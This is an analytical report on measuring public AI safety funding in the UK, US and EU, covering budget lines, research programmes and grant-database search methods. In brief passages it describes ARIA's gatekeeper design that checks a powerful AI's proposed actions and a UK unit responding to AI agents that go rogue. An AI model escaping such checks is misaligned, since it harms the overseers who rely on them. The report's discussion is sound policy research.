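Deciding what to count gets harder when a government announces money for an institute alongside other AI spending. The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute was part of a package that Reuters put at about £600 million and described as largely aimed at threats from AI. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds the individual items up to £621 million, of which £415 million goes to four security programmes. The government didn't publish that total.

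A budget line counts as AI safety in the narrow sense only if the harm it guards against comes from AI and is severe. To check that the harm comes from AI, one can ask whether the spending would still make sense if AI posed no special danger. The table gives the result for each line, in millions of pounds.

| Line | Amount | What it pays for | AI safety (narrow sense)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards | Yes |
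| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Using AI to detect and track biological threats | No, but close |
| Other biosecurity | 65 | Disease surveillance, and medical countermeasures for dangerous pathogens | No |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | No, but close |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Cyber defences that use AI agents, including a £25m challenge fund | No, but close |
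| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | Investment in British AI companies | No |
| R&D procurement scheme | 60 | Contracts for work on health and care, AI security, assurance and safe adoption | A part of unknown size |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | AI adoption by councils, businesses and colleges | No |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Research on jobs, productivity and living standards | No |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | Training in chip design | No |
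| AI Challenge Prize | 15 | AI for common problems, starting with health | No |
| **Total** | **621** | | |

The AI Economics Institute fails the second condition. It studies a harm that AI may well cause, but the philanthropic counts exclude labour-market effects. Its funding is also likely to be double counted, because the Treasury separately mentions £10 million a year for understanding how AI will change jobs, which may include the £23 million (£7.7 million a year).

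#### Biosecurity

The AI Biosecurity Lab is harder to classify. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* presented it as protection against biological threats made with the help of AI, which would put it close to AI safety. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* described a unit that would use AI to protect against future pandemics. The Treasury says the lab will "apply AI to the detection and surveillance of biological threats", which supports LBC's description. AI would be the tool, and the threat could be a natural virus.

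Advanced AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, so better detection reduces the harm that AI could do. So do vaccines, hospital ventilation and every other defence against disease, and an analyst who counted the lab for that reason would have to count most of pandemic preparedness too. Research on whether a model can help someone make a weapon fits better under the AI Security Institute, whose £120 million is already in the total.

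#### Cyber defence

The case for counting the two cyber lines is stronger, because AI is already changing the threat. Shortly before the Budget, researchers using OpenAI's systems found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and 32 British government services went offline while staff dealt with it. Attackers can use the same systems. The government presented its plans as a response to AI cyber threats, and Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* cites hostile states and AI-powered attacks as reasons for the shield.

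A total in the narrow sense should leave out the £130 million for cyber defence. States and criminals were breaking into computer networks long before AI could help them, and fixing a weakness keeps out every kind of attacker. Britain would want to find the holes in its power grid even if AI made no progress from now on. An analyst who disagrees can add the cyber funding as a separate line. The package contains £120 million of AI safety funding (19%) in the narrow sense, £250 million (40%) with the cyber lines, and £415 million (67%) if every line under the heading of security counts.

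#### Lines that changed in the Budget

After the Budget the following week, techUK put the final package at over £700 million, because the procurement scheme had grown from £60 million to £80 million and a £60 million fund for AI projects across government had been added. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reported £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Neither techUK's list nor the £621 million includes this money.

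The new unit meets both conditions more clearly than any of the biosecurity or cyber lines, because its work depends on agents escaping control. That work is incident response, so its funding belongs in a total for AI safety but probably not in one for research. If its £40 million is separate from the other lines, the package comes to about £741 million, of which £160 million (22%) is AI safety in the narrow sense. Neither figure can be converted to an annual one, because the Treasury gave a period only for the AI Economics Institute's money in its preview.

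#### The £200 million of model credits

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the AI Biosecurity Lab non-cash support worth up to £200 million, twice what the government is putting in. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's half consists of computing, credits for using its models, and access to models it restricts to trusted users. Anthropic's half is worth up to £100 million and also includes technical support.

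These credits should stay out of the total even if an analyst counts the lab. They are private contributions in kind, so they don't belong in a figure for public spending, and "up to" leaves open how much the lab will use. TechRadar's summary mixed up the sums, giving £200 million as the investment in the lab, although the article below it correctly reported £100 million from the government and £200 million in credits. Adding the credits to the £621 million would raise the package to £821 million without any more public money.

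## Public research programmes in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Governments also fund AI safety work at universities, nonprofits and companies through research programmes. These are harder to count than institutes because descriptions of much larger AI budgets also mention safety. A safety programme is a funding call whose own text makes the safety of AI systems a condition of award, so the funder would reject a good project that had no bearing on safety. A general AI budget can mention safety several times and still not meet this definition. UKRI, for example, lists among its AI work a group of fellows who study subjects such as AI regulation and safety inside government departments, but also a system for finding faults in railway power lines that it would have funded whatever its views on AI safety.

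The rule determines whether an analyst can count a programme's full value, but the kind of safety matters too. A call might require researchers to show that a self-driving car will brake for cyclists, which has little to do with severe risks from advanced AI. The analyst therefore has to read both the call and the list of funded projects.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The clearest American case is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that NSF opened in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A learning-enabled system has parts that learn from data, such as a self-driving car or a program that helps doctors make a diagnosis. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the partners planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal 2023 and half in fiscal 2024. American universities and nonprofit research organisations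 could apply for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they also ran experiments on an actual system. NSF planned at most five of the smaller grants and four of the larger ones in each round, which would total $10 million at the maximum sizes.

Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and provide a way to check it. NSF excluded projects that made a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which would include ways to stop people tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous help. An AI safety donor might well fund that security research, so the call was narrower than the philanthropic definition in this respect.

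The call was otherwise much broader. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among undesirable behaviours, which is close to what alignment researchers worry about, and it invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. But its examples of high-stakes uses were healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines, and applicants didn't have to address advanced AI.

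In October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, slightly more money and more projects than it had planned for the first round.

| Subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 4 | Princeton; Illinois and South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) with safety guarantees | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
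| Coping with unfamiliar data or environments | 2 | Wisconsin; Pennsylvania and Berkeley |
| Systems that generate text or other sequences | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| Power systems | 1 | Virginia Tech and Berkeley |

The Harvard project is the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. Its title covers both the near and the long term, and its researchers aim to prove that generative systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. The UCLA team wants to test AI programs and enforce limits on them, both to align them with human values and to prevent bias. Most of the other projects are closer to the Nebraska and Augusta project, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, whose stated aim is to help such systems avoid hazards like collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians.

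The average project received about $1 million, so a strict count of only the Harvard and UCLA projects would include about $2 million of the first round. Adding the reinforcement learning projects and the Wisconsin one, whose methods might carry over to more advanced systems, would raise this to about $5 million. These estimates are rough because NSF described each project in only a sentence or two and didn't give its budget. The difference affects the yearly totals, because the 2024 tally that shows $10 million for NSF counts the whole programme.

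#### Adjusting the $20 million

Open Philanthropy listed its $5 million contribution to the NSF programme under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. To avoid counting the contribution twice, a total that already includes Open Philanthropy's grants should add only $15 million for NSF, or $7.5 million a year if the contribution was split evenly between the two rounds.

Spread over three or four years, the first round comes to between $2.7 million and $3.6 million a year. If the second round matched its planned $10 million, the two rounds together paid for between $5.2 million and $7 million of research in 2025. The 2024 figure was probably between $3.4 million and $4.5 million, assuming the second set of projects started in the autumn, as the first did. That is less than half of the $10 million in the 2024 tally, before adjusting for subject or for Open Philanthropy's share.

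Six of the 11 projects in the first round involve more than one university, and NSF often gives each partner a separate award, so the round could appear as up to 18 records in a grant database. Counting each record as a project would overstate the number of projects, but the funding total would still be correct.

Funding totals can be wrong when a grant moves between universities. The funding website GrantEngine lists an NSF award of up to $400,000, ending in July 2027, for research to be tested on small autonomous cars. The text credits the partnership with Open Philanthropy. NSF award numbers start with the fiscal year of the application, and this one starts with 26, although the programme's last deadline was in January 2024. A researcher probably changed universities, and NSF moved the unspent money to a new award. If so, adding the original award at full value to the new one would count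 the transferred money twice.

#### What NSF has done since

NSF has archived the call, which provided for only two rounds. In 2025 it also cancelled well over a thousand existing grants across all subjects, many of them on diversity or misinformation. The first-round list predates those cuts, so each award's current value needs checking before it is included in a spending total.

AI Forge, the joint programme with DARPA, is the closest thing to a successor to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its subjects are closer to AI safety in the narrow sense than collision avoidance is, so its funding probably deserves more weight per dollar in a philanthropic-style count.

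### NSF's AI institutes and DARPA

NSF also pays for a network of AI institutes, which are groups of universities that receive several years of funding to work on a shared theme. They are unrelated to government AI safety institutes. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* introduces the programme by describing AI's promise for healthcare, national security, transport and education. The programme as a whole does not require awards to be for safety work, so its budget does not meet the rule.

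One institute in the network does have trustworthy AI as its theme: the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. It was set to receive about $20 million over five years from 2023, or about $4 million a year. Its researchers study how the public can take part in designing AI systems and what makes people trust them. This work fits the government's idea of trustworthy AI well, but hardly counts as AI safety in the narrow sense. NIST co-funds the institute, so some of the money may also be counted in the $45 million that NIST spends on AI outside its testing centre.

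DARPA has funded research on reliable AI since before NSF's first safety call. Its Assured Autonomy programme funded research on ways to keep checking machines with learning components after the military had started using them. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, funded defences against inputs designed to fool a model, a kind of work that NSF excluded. Both meet the rule, because a proposal that ignored safety or robustness would not have fit the programme's purpose. Neither was mainly about severe risks from advanced AI, so they belong in a count of trustworthy AI.

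DARPA's funding is easier to assign to particular years than NSF's. The Defense Department's annual budget documents list many DARPA programmes separately and give yearly amounts for past years, so there is no need to estimate how a multi-year total was divided.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The largest British programme that meets the rule is Safeguarded AI, which ARIA started in mid-2024 and plans to finish at the end of 2027. The original idea was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. For a system that controls part of a power grid, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid, then a specification of acceptable outcomes, such as a maximum probability of a blackout. The AI system would have to submit each proposed action with evidence that it stays within the specification. A much simpler program would check the evidence, and the action would not go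 ahead if the check failed.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's funding as £59 million, an average of about £17 million a year over three and a half years. Unusually, this figure can also be compared with accounts. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists research spending by "opportunity space", a broad area that can contain several programmes and some small exploratory grants. Mathematics for Safe AI, the area that contained Safeguarded AI, cost £2.3 million in 2024–25 and £14.6 million in 2025–26.

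By March 2026 the programme was halfway through, but ARIA had spent at most £16.9 million on it, or 29% of the headline sum. Spending the rest by the end of 2027 would take about £24 million a year. ARIA may not do so, since it doesn't try to spend up to its limit and can end its funding agreements with 60 days' notice. The gap between commitments and spending was larger across the whole agency in 2024–25, when it signed agreements worth £295 million and spent £16.5 million on research.

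Adding a quarter of the first year's spending to three quarters of the second year's gives £11.5 million for Safeguarded AI in calendar 2025. This is a better figure than £17 million, though two questions about the accounts remain.

- ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, and its accounts record an agreement with the AI Security Institute in July 2025, when that project started. They have no separate line for the contribution. If ARIA made any payments by March 2026, they may be inside the £14.6 million.
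- A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page places the programme in a different opportunity space, Trust Everything, Everywhere, which cost only £0.3 million in 2025–26. If the next accounts follow the new arrangement, spending on Mathematics for Safe AI will appear to collapse in 2026–27 even if Safeguarded AI grows.

#### The change of aim

The programme's purpose has also changed, which affects how much of its funding to count. The first plan, published in early 2024, explicitly aimed to reduce the risks of advanced AI. ARIA wanted to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should operate only through gatekeepers. In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan was new because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become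 less likely.

ARIA cancelled a strand that would have given a nonprofit £18 million to develop the machine learning for the system. It moved the money into tools that let AI agents write mathematical proofs that software and other systems behave as specified. The programme's total stayed at £59 million, so adding the old £18 million call to it would count the reassigned money twice. ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, and redirected that part of the programme to cybersecurity.

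The tools still have a good claim to be AI safety in the narrow sense, because keeping people in charge of capable AI is a central aim of the field. Ammann lists among their purposes helping people to oversee research that AI agents carry out much faster than humans could follow, and to monitor systems for signs that the assumptions behind a proof no longer hold. The same tools would also be useful for checking ordinary software.

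The case for counting the applications as AI safety funding is weaker. In one early project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and modelled how those chains operate. In a call that opened in September 2026, ARIA sought teams to build secure software components with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would then attack the components. Like Britain's new cyber defences, this work falls outside the narrow sense of AI safety.

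By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tools and still had some left for applications. It hasn't published how the £59 million is split between the two, so the narrow share can't be calculated. The programme's full spending is a reasonable upper limit, and the cybersecurity projects should be subtracted once ARIA publishes their value.

### The UK institute's open calls and the security laboratory

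Besides the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute has run two open grant competitions. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, opened in October 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects and £8.5 million set aside for the whole scheme. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 winners of grants of up to £200,000, which would total at most the same £4 million. The grants were for 12 months, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, so this is one of the few public sums that need almost no spreading across years.

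The scheme funded research on society's resilience to AI. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants* describes an approach that looks "beyond the capabilities of the models themselves", and the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* lists deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks among the risks. The call meets the counting rule, but philanthropic counts that exclude disinformation would leave out some of its projects. Counting all £4 million would therefore overstate funding for AI safety in the narrow sense.

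The second competition, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 with £5 million, also in grants of up to £200,000. It is closer to the narrow sense of AI safety, as the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists preventing AI misuse and keeping oversight and control of "highly capable systems" among the fund's purposes. The government called it the institute's first grant fund, which is true only under the institute's new name, because the Systemic Safety Grants came five months earlier. Readers who take "first" literally might leave the earlier scheme out of a total.

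The two competitions total £9 million if the institute never ran the later phases of the systemic scheme, and £13.5 million if it spent all of the £8.5 million and the Challenge Fund was new money. The lower figure is safer, because only the first phase has a published list of winners. The institute's grants most likely come out of its own budget, so they shouldn't be added to it. UKRI's engineering and physical sciences funder, EPSRC, and its business arm, Innovate UK, were partners in the systemic scheme, but the government hasn't said whether they contributed money or only helped to run it.

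The UK government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with an initial £8 million (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the institute. Its stated purpose was to assess the effect of AI on national security and stay ahead in what the government called an AI arms race.

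The laboratory isn't an open call, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to it. Its study of how hostile states might use AI is close to the institute's work on misuse, while its aim of giving Britain better AI for its own security is a defence matter. The £8 million should go on a separate line until the laboratory publishes its projects. It can't be converted to an annual figure, because the only indication of the period it covers is the word "initial", and private companies may have added money since.

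### UKRI's £1.6 billion

These British programmes are all small compared with UKRI's spending on AI. In February 2026 the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* announced that UKRI would put £1.6 billion directly into AI from 2026 to 2030, or about £400 million a year. The annual figure is about 27 times what ARIA spent on Mathematics for Safe AI in 2025–26. One of UKRI's six priorities for the money is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI". The others are technology development, AI for research, skills, economic growth, and data and infrastructure.

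UKRI has not published a figure for the trustworthy AI priority, and it would be a mistake to estimate one by dividing the total by six. That would give trustworthy AI about £67 million a year, almost exactly the AI Security Institute's whole budget, but there is no evidence that the priorities receive equal shares. UKRI has already assigned some of the money to other things, including up to £250 million for computing capacity, up to £137 million for AI in scientific discovery and £36 million for a Cambridge supercomputer. Together these could take up £423 million, more than a quarter of the total.

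Even a small share of the £1.6 billion would be significant. If 1% paid for AI safety, it would add £4 million a year, and about 3.6% would match ARIA's £14.6 million. Analysts can only find the share by looking at individual grants, most of which UKRI has yet to make. Past grants give some guide, but the new strategy also favours explainable AI and systems with a human in the loop, so the mix of projects may change.

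The £1.6 billion is hard to combine with the other British figures. It includes work that UKRI does for the government's science department, so money for a joint scheme could appear in both budgets. The government described this work as subject to change. The figure also leaves out AI research that UKRI funds through its ordinary programmes, which probably fund many of the relevant university grants.

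### The European Union

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds research through published topics. For each topic, the European Commission describes the results it wants and sets an indicative budget, and groups of organisations from several countries compete for the money. The topic text therefore serves the same purpose as an NSF call. If it requires applicants to make AI systems safe or robust, every project under it meets the rule. If it only asks them to "take account of" trustworthiness, an analyst has to judge each project individually.

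CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of the projects it funds, makes the counting fairly easy. Each record lists a project's objectives, dates, partners, funding topic, total cost and EU contribution. The EU contribution is the figure to use for EU public funding, because the total cost can include money from the partners. Funding for British and Swiss partners is harder to count, because their own governments paid for much of their participation in the early years of Horizon Europe. That money is also public, but the British part would already be in a total that includes UKRI's whole budget.

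Project titles are a less reliable guide than project records. TAILOR, a network of more than 50 organisations, has "trustworthy AI" in its full name. The EU's previous research programme supported it with about €12 million from 2020. Its members worked on combining machine learning with logical reasoning and optimisation, and used "trustworthy" in much the same broad sense as governments do. Much of the money paid for coordination between laboratories. SAFEXPLAIN began in 2022 with about €4 million over three years, and its partners tried to make deep learning fit the safety standards for cars, trains and spacecraft. Safety is more central to SAFEXPLAIN than to TAILOR, but only in the sense of vehicle safety. Neither project would add much to a total that counts only AI safety in the narrow sense.

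The AI Office's contracts fit the narrow sense of AI safety better. In 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in lots covering chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, among other subjects. It needs this help to enforce the EU's AI law on the most capable models. The British institute studies almost the same risks, so the contracts belong in a narrow total, although some of the work may be routine testing.

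Searching only CORDIS would miss the contracts, because the EU publishes them in a separate database, Tenders Electronic Daily. A tender gives the most that the office expects to pay, so the figure to count is in the award notice, which also names the winners. A nonprofit among the winners might already appear on a donor's grant list for similar work.

### The programmes compared

The table gives annual values in each programme's own currency, with a dash where a value isn't available here. The figures for TRAILS and the European programmes are rounded headline sums, so any total should use the exact amounts from the award records.

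| Programme | Years | Annual value | Wording or aim that qualifies it | Who else paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | Awards in 2023 and 2024, for up to four years | $10m awarded a year, or $5.2m to $7m of research in 2025 | Projects had to focus on safety | Open Philanthropy, $5m of the $20m |
| AI Forge (US) | – | – | Interpretability, control and robustness | NSF and DARPA share the cost |
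| TRAILS (US) | 2023 to 2028 | About $4m | Trustworthy AI | NIST |
| DARPA's two robustness programmes (US) | – | – | Assurance, and resistance to deception | – |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | Mid-2024 to 2027 | At most £2.3m in 2024–25 and £14.6m in 2025–26 | Mathematical guarantees of safety | None named |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | 12-month grants, from a call in October 2024 | Up to £4m | Resilience of society to AI risks | EPSRC and Innovate UK were partners, but their shares are unpublished |
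| Challenge Fund (UK) | From 2025 | – (£5m in total) | Misuse, oversight and control | None named |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research (UK) | From 2024 | – (£8m at first) | Effect of AI on national security | The government invited industry to invest |
| UKRI's AI budget (UK) | 2026 to 2030 | £400m | None for the budget as a whole | Includes work for the science department |
| TAILOR (EU) | From 2020 | About €3m to €4m | Trustworthy AI | – |
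| SAFEXPLAIN (EU) | 2022 to 2025 | About €1.3m | Safety standards for vehicles and spacecraft | – |
| AI Office contracts (EU) | From 2025 | – (about €9m in total) | Severe risks from the most capable models | – |

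## Finding university grants in Dimensions and other databases

Safety programmes that issue a call for proposals are fairly easy to find. But most public money for university research comes through general schemes, so analysts have to search individual grant records to find the part that funds safety. The obvious place to start is Dimensions, a commercial database that puts records from hundreds of funders into one format.

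Dimensions, a database run by Digital Science, links grants to publications, patents, clinical trials and policy documents. *A Guide to the Dimensions Data Approach* (Bode, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) counted 6.8 million grants from 670 funders, worth $455,000 each on average. The database has since grown to more than 8 million grants from about 700 funders, worth about $2.6 trillion. According to Becker's *Dimensions Basics*, the grant records come directly from funders, from funders' public data services, and from websites that the company crawls. The free version covers publications but not grants, which require an institutional subscription, although individual researchers can ask for access.

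Most grant records contain a title, an abstract, the funder's name, a grant number, start and end dates and an amount, according to Dimensions' *Grants*. Digital Science's software then adds two things that funders record inconsistently:

- **The institution.** Universities appear under many names, in some cases hundreds, so the software matches each name to a list of more than 109,000 organisations.
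- **The subject.** A machine-learning model reads the record and assigns categories from the official research classification of Australia and New Zealand. Dimensions uses 22 broad divisions and 171 narrower groups.

The subject groups are about as specific as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". None is as specific as AI safety, so the subject label can only narrow a search for safety grants.

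Funders also rarely publish full grant applications, so a search for grants covers only titles and abstracts. For publications, Dimensions can often search the whole article. Bode and colleagues found about 60,000 publications with "CRISPR", a gene-editing method, in the title or abstract, and more than 287,000 with it anywhere in the text. If a computer scientist plans to study how models deceive their users but describes the project as "reliable language generation", a search for "deception" won't find the grant.

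### The funders' own databases

NSF, the European Commission and UKRI each publish their own grants in a free database.

| Database | Grants covered | Amounts shown | Subject labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | About 700 funders worldwide | Value of the award, if the funder publishes it | Assigned by a machine-learning model |
| NSF Award Search | NSF | Total NSF intends to pay, and amount committed so far | The NSF programme that paid |
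| CORDIS | EU research programmes | Total cost and EU contribution, including each partner's share | The funding topic, and a science vocabulary |
| Gateway to Research | UKRI's research councils and Innovate UK | UKRI's contribution, but usually nothing for individual doctoral students | Topics, which some councils weight by percentage |

For a single country, the funder's database is usually better than Dimensions. NSF's records identify the programme behind each award, so an analyst can retrieve every Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant without guessing keywords. NSF also funds some grants in yearly instalments, and only its records separate the money committed so far from the money planned. Dimensions is more useful for comparing countries or finding funders an analyst might otherwise miss. A careful count would use Dimensions to find grants and the funders' databases to confirm the amounts.

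### CSET's count of American AI grants

In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) used Dimensions to study US government grants for AI. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They examined 235,692 federal grants that started between January 2017 and May 2023, and counted as AI every grant that Dimensions had put in the category "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing".

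Dimensions listed 64 American funders, some of them whole departments and others single offices. With help from outside experts, the researchers regrouped them into 45 agencies, merging NSF's directorates into NSF and removing state bodies. They also checked 200 random records by hand and found that the software had rarely matched a grant to the wrong recipient. Most of the mistakes involved organisations with abbreviated or generic names.

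The search found 19,459 AI grants, or about 8% of the total. An average of about 3,200 started each year from 2017 to 2022, with no upward trend.

| Funder | AI grants | Share of the funder's grants |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8,800 | 13% |
| Navy | 2,300 | 28% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 2,000 | 2% |

Companies received 23% of the AI grants, compared with 6% of grants in all other fields. Universities' share was about the same in AI as elsewhere, so other recipients, such as nonprofits and hospitals, received a smaller share in AI. A count that covers only universities would miss the company grants.

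Schoeberl and Dohmen warn that agencies report their grants very differently, which limits any study of American grants, however it collects the data. For example, Dimensions lists the Department of Defense as a funder, although according to the study the department awards no competitive grants itself. The data also show NIST giving more than 90% of its grants to companies, which is surprising because NIST also funds university research. The database probably held mostly NIST's awards to small businesses. If so, a search for NIST's university grants on trustworthy AI would find very little, whatever terms it used.

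The study didn't look at topics within AI, and the researchers recommend that as the next step. AI safety grants would be a subset of its 19,459 grants, so if 1% concerned AI safety, there would be about 195. Anyone repeating the search would also need to change the category, which comes from the 2008 version of the classification. The 2020 version has separate groups for artificial intelligence, machine learning and computer vision.

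### The OECD's count by key words

The OECD has tried searching for words in project descriptions instead of relying on subject labels. Its Fundstat project collects records of research awards from government funders, and the OECD describes it as experimental and meant to complement official statistics. The first study to use Fundstat was the OECD's *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* in 2021.

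The researchers sorted keywords into two groups. Core terms, such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", refer only to AI. Other terms are ambiguous, such as "neural network", which can mean a computer program or part of a brain. They counted a project as AI-related if its abstract contained at least one core term or at least two ambiguous ones.

The team started the list with two existing sets of AI terms. It then found related terms, first in AI journals and then in the funders' own records, using word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. People removed the terms that were too vague. If a funder's records were confidential, the OECD could send its code to the funder, which ran the search and returned only the results.

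*A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* covers 13 funding streams in eight countries and the EU. AI-related funding rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost $3.6 billion in 2019, but some of that growth came from streams whose records start after 2001. For the streams with data throughout, funding rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018.

The OECD and CSET agree fairly well about NSF. CSET classed 13% of NSF grants as AI, and the OECD estimated that AI received between 10% and 15% of NSF funding in 2019. They disagree about NIH, the US medical research agency. CSET found few AI grants there, while the OECD ranked NIH among the world's largest funders of AI research. This is probably mainly because the OECD also counted projects that use existing AI tools to make a new contribution to another field. The OECD would count a project that uses machine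 learning to find tumours in scans, but Dimensions would more likely label it as cancer research.

AI safety grants can be searched for by subject label or by key word. A search by subject label would miss a law professor's grant on liability for autonomous agents, because Dimensions would file it under law. A key word search would find that grant, along with many others that mention safety only in passing.

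More recent Fundstat work uses a trained model instead of a word list. OECD's *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (2025) describes a model trained on researchers' ratings of how relevant their own projects were to the United Nations' development goals. A model for AI safety could be trained the same way by asking grant holders whether their work reduces severe risks from advanced AI, though some would have an incentive to say yes.

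### A query for AI safety

Nobody appears to have published a Dimensions query for AI safety grants, or a total based on one. For *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists sorted a sample of NSF grants by hand, but it studied trustworthy AI and used NSF's own database. The closest automated tool is a model that finds AI safety articles, not grants. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, trained the model and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, according to *Still a drop in the bucket*. ETO aimed to include "everything in the ballpark" and warns that the model sometimes picks out articles on other subjects.

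Analysts can still use a list of articles to find grants, because researchers usually acknowledge their funders and Dimensions extracts those acknowledgements. In July 2023, Dimensions held 22 million links between publications and grants. Starting from AI safety articles, an analyst could find grants whose abstracts don't mention safety. The analyst would have to read each grant to check that it is relevant, since authors often thank every funder who supported them that year.

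A direct search could borrow the OECD's two groups of terms.

| Terms | Group | What else they find |
|---|---|---|
| "AI safety", "AI alignment" | Core | AI tools for safety at work |
| "Mechanistic interpretability", "scalable oversight", "reward hacking" | Core | Very little, but few abstracts use them |
| "Interpretability", "explainable" | Ambiguous | Models that read medical scans or score loans |
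| "Alignment" | Ambiguous | DNA sequences, teeth, company strategy |
| "Formal verification" | Ambiguous | Computer chips and ordinary software |
| "Robustness", "safety" | Ambiguous | Most of engineering |

A grant would count if it had one core term, or if it had two ambiguous terms and one of the AI subject labels. Without the label requirement, a genetics project on robust methods for DNA alignment would qualify.

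### From a query to a total

A query returns a list of grants, which becomes a yearly total in six steps.

1. **Write the query.** The analyst records the exact terms, the filters and the date, because Dimensions changes every month.
2. **Remove duplicates.** The same grant may appear twice if Dimensions received it from two sources, or if it moved between universities. Separate awards that NSF makes to the partners in one project aren't duplicates, so they all stay. When one grant lists several universities, its value should count once, not once for each.
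3. **Check a sample by hand.** Two people read the same random sample and decide separately whether each grant fits a written definition. Where they disagree, the definition probably needs work.
4. **Estimate precision and recall.** Precision is the share of retrieved grants that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant grants that the query retrieves.
5. **Annualise.** The analyst keeps only the part of each grant's value that falls in the chosen year.
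6. **Correct and sum.** The analyst multiplies the annualised total by precision and divides it by recall.

The correction in the last step follows from the definitions of precision and recall. Multiplying the query's total by precision leaves only the relevant money that the query found. Recall is the fraction of all relevant money that the query found, so dividing by recall gives the total relevant money.

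Precision is easy to estimate by checking a sample of the grants a query returns. Recall is harder because it also depends on the relevant grants the query misses. Reading a random sample of the grants it didn't return doesn't work well. If 1% of AI grants concerned AI safety, a sample of 200 would contain about two, too few for a reliable estimate. It is better to collect a set of relevant grants without using the query and see how many of them the query finds.

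Funding notices and lists of winners from safety programmes can each supply part of that set. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of American grants, compared notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs) with spending records and identified 407 awards that funded AI or encouraged its use. It found that the spending records were often unclear or incomplete, and that the notices revealed AI grants the records didn't show.

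#### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much public money went to AI safety research at American universities in 2025. All the numbers are invented. A database query finds 640 grants that were active throughout the year, of which 40 are duplicates. The other 600 total $300 million and last four years each, so they provide $75 million a year.

Suppose a query returns 600 grants. An analyst reads 150 of them, chosen at random, and judges 45 relevant, so the estimated precision is 30%. The analyst has also collected 40 relevant grants from other sources. The query found 24 of these, so the estimated recall is 60%.

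| Method | Calculation | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | | $75m |
| Precision only | $75m × 0.3 | $22.5m |
| Recall only | $75m ÷ 0.6 | $125m |
| Both | $75m × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 | $37.5m |

The corrected total of $37.5 million is half the original one. Correcting only for precision takes just a day or two of reading, but it would give a figure 40% too low. With samples of 150 and 40, sampling error alone gives the corrected total a range of about $26 million to $53 million.

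A narrower query, using only the core terms, might find grants worth $12 million a year with a precision of 90% and a recall of 30%. The corrected total would be $36 million, almost the same as for the broad query, although the uncorrected totals differ by a factor of six. But the narrow query's corrected total is much more sensitive to errors in the recall estimate. If the true recall were 20%, the total would be $54 million, and if it were 40%, $27 million. For the broad query, an error of ten points either way gives a total between $32 million and $45 million.

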